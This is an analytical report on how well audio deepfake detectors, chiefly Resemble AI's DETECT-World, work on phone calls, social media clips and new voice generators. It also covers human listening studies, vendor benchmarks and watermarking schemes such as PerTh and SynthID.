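Even a correct alarm does not establish fraud. Male (2026), in *Agentic AI bots aren't the enemy*, argues that most AI agents now calling contact centres are legitimate, sent by customers or partners to check a balance or chase a claim. Male works for Reality Defender, which sells a way to sort these calls, but the point holds for any detector of synthetic speech. Resemble offers a watermark that authorised AI callers can carry, and its *A fraud-detecting sidekick for every agent, every call* explains that Agent Assist raises an alert if the watermark is missing. A harmless agent built with another company's voice software would therefore trigger an alert. The synthetic-speech check would also not flag a human fraudster using their own voice.

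### A newsroom and a private person

A newsroom usually checks a recording because someone already doubts it. If a leaked clip has a 50% chance of being fake, a "fake" label at DETECT-World's benchmark error rates would be right more than 99% of the time, compared with 13% in the bank example. The difference comes entirely from the share of fakes among the recordings checked.

Leaked clips are rarely as clean as benchmark clips, though. Suppose heavy compression raised the FPR to 10% and the FNR to 20% (again, invented numbers). A "fake" label would then be right about 89% of the time, and a clip labelled real would have an 18% chance of being fake. A newsroom has time to ask the source for the original file, look at which chunks scored high, and contact the supposed speaker. Resemble offers journalists free access, and zero retention could matter for confidential material.

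A private person who checks one clip has less evidence, and the extension's advice is too reassuring. Resemble AI's *Detect AI-generated content while browsing* pairs an "authentic" verdict with the words "no action needed". If the clip is a voice message from a relative asking for money, the recipient should call the relative on a known number whatever the verdict. The company says "uncertain" results are common for heavily compressed or low-quality media, which includes much of what people see on social media. The extension also can't listen to a phone call.

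### What phone lines and meeting software do to the audio

A narrowband phone call carries only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, which removes much of the hiss of an "s" and any traces that a generator leaves above that range. The codec, which compresses the sound for transmission, alters what remains. G.711, used on landlines, stores each audio sample less precisely but keeps the general waveform. Mobile codecs such as AMR send a compact description of the voice, from which the receiving end rebuilds the speech. A genuine caller's voice on a mobile call therefore arrives partly resynthesised, so the codec could cause false alarms as well as hide fakes.

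Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, found that detectors often perform poorly on audio degraded by codecs and lost data, and that adding such damage to the training audio helped considerably. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) included a test on real phone calls, with synthetic speech either fed directly into the line or played aloud. Training on fakes that had gone through the phone network improved accuracy by 39% in the laboratory and 57% on the real-world test, and the paper concludes that this mattered more than using a larger model. For a call centre, Resemble's training audio is therefore probably more important than the size of its model.

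Resemble AI's *Introducing Telephony Optimized Deepfake Detection Model* (2025) announces support for the codecs G.711, G.729, AMR-WB and Opus, better handling of lost data, and a "significant accuracy breakthrough". It includes no error rates from before or after these changes.

Podonos has prepared a test that could supply results for phone calls. It put its 4,524 clips through five codec settings for narrowband calls and four for wideband calls, which carry frequencies up to 7,000 Hz. Some codecs damage speech much more than others. A speech recogniser got 11% of words wrong after the old GSM mobile codec, but about 5% after G.711. Resemble's announcement does not name GSM, narrowband AMR or EVS (a codec for 4G and 5G calls), all of which are in the test. Podonos had published no results for these phone versions as of its 29 October 2026 release, and Selvarajan and colleagues still knew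 of none in November.

Resemble reports that in meetings, DETECT-World is 97% accurate on Teams and Zoom, 91% on Google Meet and 90% on Webex. Resemble doesn't describe the test, and the figures may combine audio and video, so they aren't directly comparable with the 99.47% from Podonos. If the error rate were the same for real and fake participants, one in ten genuine Webex participants would trigger an alert, so it would be a bad idea to end meetings automatically in response.

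### How long a result takes

Resemble AI promises a score in under 300 milliseconds, but its marketing also gives other figures. The Agent Assist page gives both under 300 and under 200, and the trade-fair page gives under 500. The Podonos table lists 1,164 milliseconds for DETECT-3B Omni and 399 for DETECT-World.

TB and colleagues present the difference between those last two figures as a 66% reduction, but the two were measured differently. Podonos measured the older one, which includes the network round trip. The newer one comes from Resemble, and vendors generally measure on their own hardware. The actual network delay is unknown, but if it made up 500 of the 1,164 milliseconds and the newer figure includes none, the model's processing time fell by about 40%. Podonos also cautions that timings vary with region, network and the number of files processed together.

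In a live call, the wait for enough speech matters more than these differences. The detector needs about four seconds of audio to start its analysis, and Resemble AI's *AI impersonation detection for every conversation* says it flags a call in about five seconds. That is quick enough to stop a transfer, but an agent will already have greeted the caller.

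## Whether detection can keep up with new synthetic voices

All the error rates given so far come from tests on speech from generators that existed at the time. A bank that buys a detector today will also need it to catch voices from generators released next year. How well it does so depends on how far its accuracy drops when a new generator appears and how quickly the vendor can restore it.

### The case against classifiers

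A classifier learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, and a new generator may leave different ones. Traces may also get fainter as synthetic speech improves, until they are smaller than the ordinary differences between real recordings. Anyone can buy access to a commercial detector, so people who make fakes can find out which ones it catches and what they still need to fix. The vendor often never hears about the fakes that got through. It also has to cover every generator in circulation, because a fraudster needs only one that evades detection.

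The best-known evidence for this view, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), is now out of date. It tested three open-source detectors on 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024, on social media and on the free checking service TrueMedia.org. It measured each detector's AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real clip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The three detectors had reached 0.99 or 1.00 on the academic tests in their original publications, but they reached only 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58 on the 2024 audio. The average drop of 48% understates the loss, because an AUC of about 0.5 is no better than guessing.

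Chandra and colleagues then retrained the three detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 86%, close to the 89% of the best commercial audio detector they tried. Resemble was not among the vendors. The 89% is probably too high, because when the labellers couldn't trace a clip's origin, they called it fake only if they heard something wrong and at least two commercial detectors agreed. The test therefore probably contains too few fakes that such detectors miss. The retrained models were trained and tested on fakes from the same year, so their improvement shows that a detector can catch up with existing generators but not whether it can anticipate new ones.

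Most downloadable detectors still fail on current voices. In the October 2026 Podonos results, nine of 11 were between 48% and 63% accurate, on a test where guessing gives 50%. Selvarajan and colleagues blame old training data, since many of these models learned from ASVspoof 2019, whose fakes come from generators of 2018 or earlier. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model with the lowest score was trained on the much newer ASVspoof 5. Poor default thresholds probably lowered some scores too. One of the other two detectors, from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, wrongly flagged only 0.4% of real clips but missed 58.6% of the fakes.

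The eleventh, pellav2 from the vendor Pella Research, reached 95.82%, slightly ahead of Pindrop's commercial product. So a classifier that anyone can download can detect modern synthetic voices.

### Harder recordings

Audio from social media is another matter. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, gathered 24,529 short clips of 180 public figures from seven platforms, in 14 languages, and ran 11 research detectors on them. About a quarter of the clips were fake. These are the equal error rates of four of the detectors on two older tests and on the new one:

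| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | In-The-Wild | ML-ITW |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R encoder with AASIST classifier | 0.15% | 7.25% | 49.40% |
| ML_SSLFG (self-supervised encoder) | 0.45% | 5.06% | 40.49% |
| ALLM4ADD (audio language model) | 0.43% | 26.99% | 43.70% |
| AASIST without a pretrained encoder | 1.89% | 52.13% | 41.85% |

All 11 detectors had an EER between about 40% and 50% on the new clips, which is little better than guessing. Training data made a large difference. When Li and colleagues trained the first detector in the table on eight datasets in turn, without changing its design, its EER on ML-ITW ranged from 27.65% to 49.4%. Even at 27.65%, it would misjudge more than a quarter of both real and fake clips, which is too many for a bank or a newsroom.

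Some of the errors may come from how the test clips were labelled. Li and colleagues counted a clip as fake if the video said that AI had made the voice, or if the words were badly out of character for the speaker. They left out doubtful cases, but a video with a synthetic voice can also contain stretches of real speech. The results also vary widely by language. ML_SSLFG had an EER of 1.4% in Hebrew and 80% in French, and a figure above 50% means it tended to score the real clips as more fake than the fakes. Some languages have few clips, so the figures for individual languages are unreliable. Li and colleagues did not test any commercial product, and Resemble's could do far better, although it uses the same family of encoder as the first detector in the table.

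Ordinary audio processing can also make detectors less accurate, even when the generator is familiar. In *DeePen*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) tested unnamed commercial detectors and found that everyday audio edits could cut the best system's accuracy from 99% to about 78%. Retraining an open detector on edited audio fixed some weaknesses but not others. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, Interspeech 2025), playing audio through a speaker and re-recording it raised the best open-source detector's equal error rate from 4.7% to 18.2%. Retraining reduced it only to about 11%.

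*Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) tested ten detectors on audio damaged in 18 ways and found that larger models and models trained on damaged audio tended to cope better. But *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a competition using more than 100,000 compressed, noisy or echoing clips, mostly in Asian languages and English, concludes from the 22 final entries that such conditions remain difficult.

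### The case for classifiers

A vendor that can retrain its detector quickly enough doesn't have to predict new generators. Many cloning tools are on sale or free to download, so a detection company can often produce its own training clips soon after a release. Obaid Ahmed (2026), Resemble's head of product, reports in *The Watermark Can't Be Optional Anymore. So We Made It the Default* that the detector reached 99% accuracy on NVIDIA's Magpie speech model "after another round of training". The post doesn't give the accuracy before that round or the time it took, both of which would be more useful to a buyer than the 99% figure.

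According to TB and colleagues, DETECT-World's training speeds this up by continually shifting towards the sources the model currently gets wrong, so the model automatically trains more on the output of a newly added generator. They describe this for images and video, and Resemble may or may not do the same for audio. The company also looks for weaknesses in its production audio detector and retrains on what it finds. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) report that real speech was easier to push towards "fake" than fake speech towards "real".

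The most impressive figure in favour of classifiers comes from Podonos. On its fixed set of clips, the lowest published error rate fell from 1.95% (88 errors) on 5 May 2026 to 0.07% (three errors) on 29 October. The number of systems with at least 95% accuracy rose from two to 13. There are good results elsewhere too, as Modulate reports an average EER of 1.1% across the 14 public datasets of Speech DF Arena.

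However, the fall in the Podonos error rate doesn't measure how well detectors handle new generators. The clips stayed the same while the detectors changed, so by October vendors had had months to train on generators that were already out in May. Podonos acknowledges that its test set will need to add new generators as they appear. The rate also fell partly because new detectors joined the table. These included the September and October leaders, which may have been nearly as good in May. Resemble's drop from 88 errors to 24 is better evidence of progress because it compares two models from one company, but it only shows improvement on synthetic voices from early 2026.

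### How people compare

A detector with these weaknesses may still be better than an attentive listener. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 volunteers made 35,532 judgments of real recordings and fakes from 138 generators. The volunteers were right 68.7% of the time. Selvarajan and colleagues quote this figure as 69% for recognising synthetic speech, but it also includes judgments of real recordings. Listeners correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real clips.

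In a similar game in 2021, both figures were about 73%. Listeners have therefore become more suspicious of real voices, while their overall success with fakes has barely changed. Their success varied by generator, and they caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services. At these rates, an agent who judged callers by ear would suspect more than a third of the genuine ones.

The reference detector in the game was right 94.5% of the time. It did worst on generators that, like Chatterbox, build speech piece by piece as a language model builds text, catching 83.7% of their fakes. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, because the game more often played the fakes that people found hardest. But it also favours them, because they knew they were listening for fakes, whereas someone who answers the phone to a familiar voice has little reason to doubt it. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*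 (2026) argues that studies which separate listening from its everyday setting overestimate how well people detect fakes.

### DETECT-World and unseen generators

TB and colleagues claim that DETECT-World's physical checks let it catch unseen generators, because "the physics do not change when a new generator launches". They cite follow-up research on V-JEPA, whose prediction error rose sharply on physically implausible videos although nobody had trained it to recognise them.

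TB and colleagues' main example is Haotian AI, a real-time face-swap tool whose makers market it to scammers for use on video calls. They report that DETECT-World detected it with about 95% accuracy without prior exposure to it. They also cite an investigation by the news site 404 Media, in which leading academic detectors classified nearly all of the tool's output as authentic.

This is encouraging for video, but the test is internal, and the company gives neither the number of clips nor the false-positive rate. It is the kind of vendor-controlled result that Zohaib Ahmed himself has called hard to compare. Haotian was a new product, but the training data included other real-time face-swap tools, so DETECT-World may have caught it from traces that such tools share. The argument about physics is also incomplete, because generators get better at imitating physical effects even though the laws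 stay the same. A shadow check can't detect a fake whose shadows are correct.

The checks that Resemble describes all need a picture, so the argument doesn't apply to a voice on the phone. Similar checks for speech might test whether a human throat could have made a sound or whether the echo fits a single room, but Resemble doesn't describe any.

For audio, the announcement includes the Podonos result and three synthetic clips, each scored above 99%. All three generators date from 2025, so their output could have been in the training data. One of them, Orpheus, also appears in *The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, June 2026), and Müller is a contributor to DETECT-World. In July, Obaid Ahmed wrote that early tests of a forthcoming model showed accuracy in the high nineties on unseen generators. He did not name the generators or say whether they produced sound or pictures. The most relevant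 audio figure is still the 94% for DETECT-2B in 2024, which came from a company test on generation methods absent from training.

For a convincing test, Resemble would freeze its audio model and threshold, and an outside tester would then collect speech from generators released after the freeze, along with new recordings of real people. The tester would pass some of both through phone codecs and report the misses for each generator separately, because an average can hide a failure. A detector that catches 99.5% of the fakes from nine new generators and 50% from a tenth averages about 94.6%, but fraudsters would soon switch to the tenth. A few hundred clips per generator would be enough for a first test. Out of 300 fakes, a detector that catches 99% misses about three, and one that catches 95% misses about 15. Repeating the test after each retraining would show how long a new generator goes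 undetected.

### Selling both clones and detection

Resemble AI argues that making voice clones helps it detect them, partly by supplying training data. Obaid Ahmed says that by building new kinds of generator, the company also learns how they work before fraudsters use them. It released four free speech models in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

Ahmed's best example is that a detector trained on fakes with an inaudible watermark and real speech without one can learn to detect the watermark instead of the signs of synthesis. Müller and Debus demonstrated this by training two copies of an open detector that differed only in whether the training fakes carried PerTh, Resemble's watermark. The copy trained on watermarked fakes did worse on unwatermarked audio, with an equal error rate of 27.4% on In-The-Wild compared with 18.7% for the other copy. It also wrongly flagged 58% of real recordings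 that carried the watermark, compared with 0.3% for the other copy.

They found a milder form of the problem in an unnamed commercial detector. Its false-positive rate on 100 real clips rose from 4% to 13% when the clips had the PerTh watermark, and the vendor confirmed that it had trained the detector on a lot of speech from Chatterbox and related models. The detector still caught nearly all the fakes, with or without the watermark. Adding the watermark to both real and fake training clips removed the effect in the open detector, and Ahmed says Resemble trains its own detector this way.

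Ahmed's conclusion that only a company that builds both the watermark and the detector would catch such a problem goes too far. PerTh is open source, and Müller and Debus published the remedy, so any vendor can now use it. Resemble's data advantage is also limited. It can make as many clips as it likes with its own models, but the generators it hasn't seen belong to others, and it has to collect their output as its competitors do. Two of those competitors now rank above it on Podonos.

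Resemble also has a conflict of interest. Each free cloning model it releases adds to the supply of synthetic voices, and so to the demand for detection. Its voice customers want speech without flaws, but its detector relies on some of those flaws. On the other hand, the company marks its own synthetic speech by default, and it would be embarrassed if one of its clones escaped its own detector. There is no sign that it has weakened either product to help the other.

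Resemble employees helped to write much of the research in this area, including the replay, listening and watermark studies above. Several of the findings are awkward for companies that sell detectors, which makes deliberate bias unlikely. Still, a buyer who wants independent evidence has fewer studies to use than the number of papers suggests.

### Watermarks

Watermarking avoids the need to keep up with new generators, as long as they embed a mark. The decoder looks for a mark such as PerTh instead of flaws in the speech, so it can work just as well when the voice is perfect, and speech from a service's newest model is detectable from the day the model is released.

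Resemble has offered its PerTh watermark since 2023 and released a new version in June 2026 that also marks images, video and text. Ahmed claims close to 99.9% accuracy in detecting the mark. In the same month ElevenLabs, one of the best-known sellers of synthetic voices, adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark. Fletcher writes in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that the company began with text to speech for free users, and that the mark survives trimming, changes of speed and conversion to other file types. According to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, the company plans to extend SynthID to all products and subscription tiers during July, and none of its audio from before June carries the mark. Neither Ahmed nor Fletcher gives results for phone calls. Müller and Debus cite a review of 22 watermarking schemes in which none survived every kind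 of distortion.

Regulation will push more companies in this direction. Ahmed explains that from 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act requires new AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue. But fraudsters can avoid the mark by using an older model, which doesn't add one, or by running an open model on their own computer and leaving it out. Müller and Debus left it out to get unmarked clips from six open generators for their experiments.

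A missing mark is therefore only weak evidence that a call is genuine. Suppose 60 of the 100 synthetic calls in the earlier bank example come from services that mark their speech, and the bank can read every mark. It would find those 60, but a call without a mark would still have a 1 in 2,500 chance of being synthetic, down from 1 in 1,000 before the check. The remaining 40 would probably include most of the fraud, because honest users have no reason to avoid a marked service. The bank would also need a decoder for each scheme, since one built for SynthID can't be expected to read PerTh.

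Speech without a watermark still has to be judged by its sound. According to ElevenLabs' *Audio detector*, the company's tool looks for the watermark first and uses a classifier if it finds none. That classifier predicts only whether ElevenLabs made the clip, so it can't identify synthetic voices from anyone else's generator.
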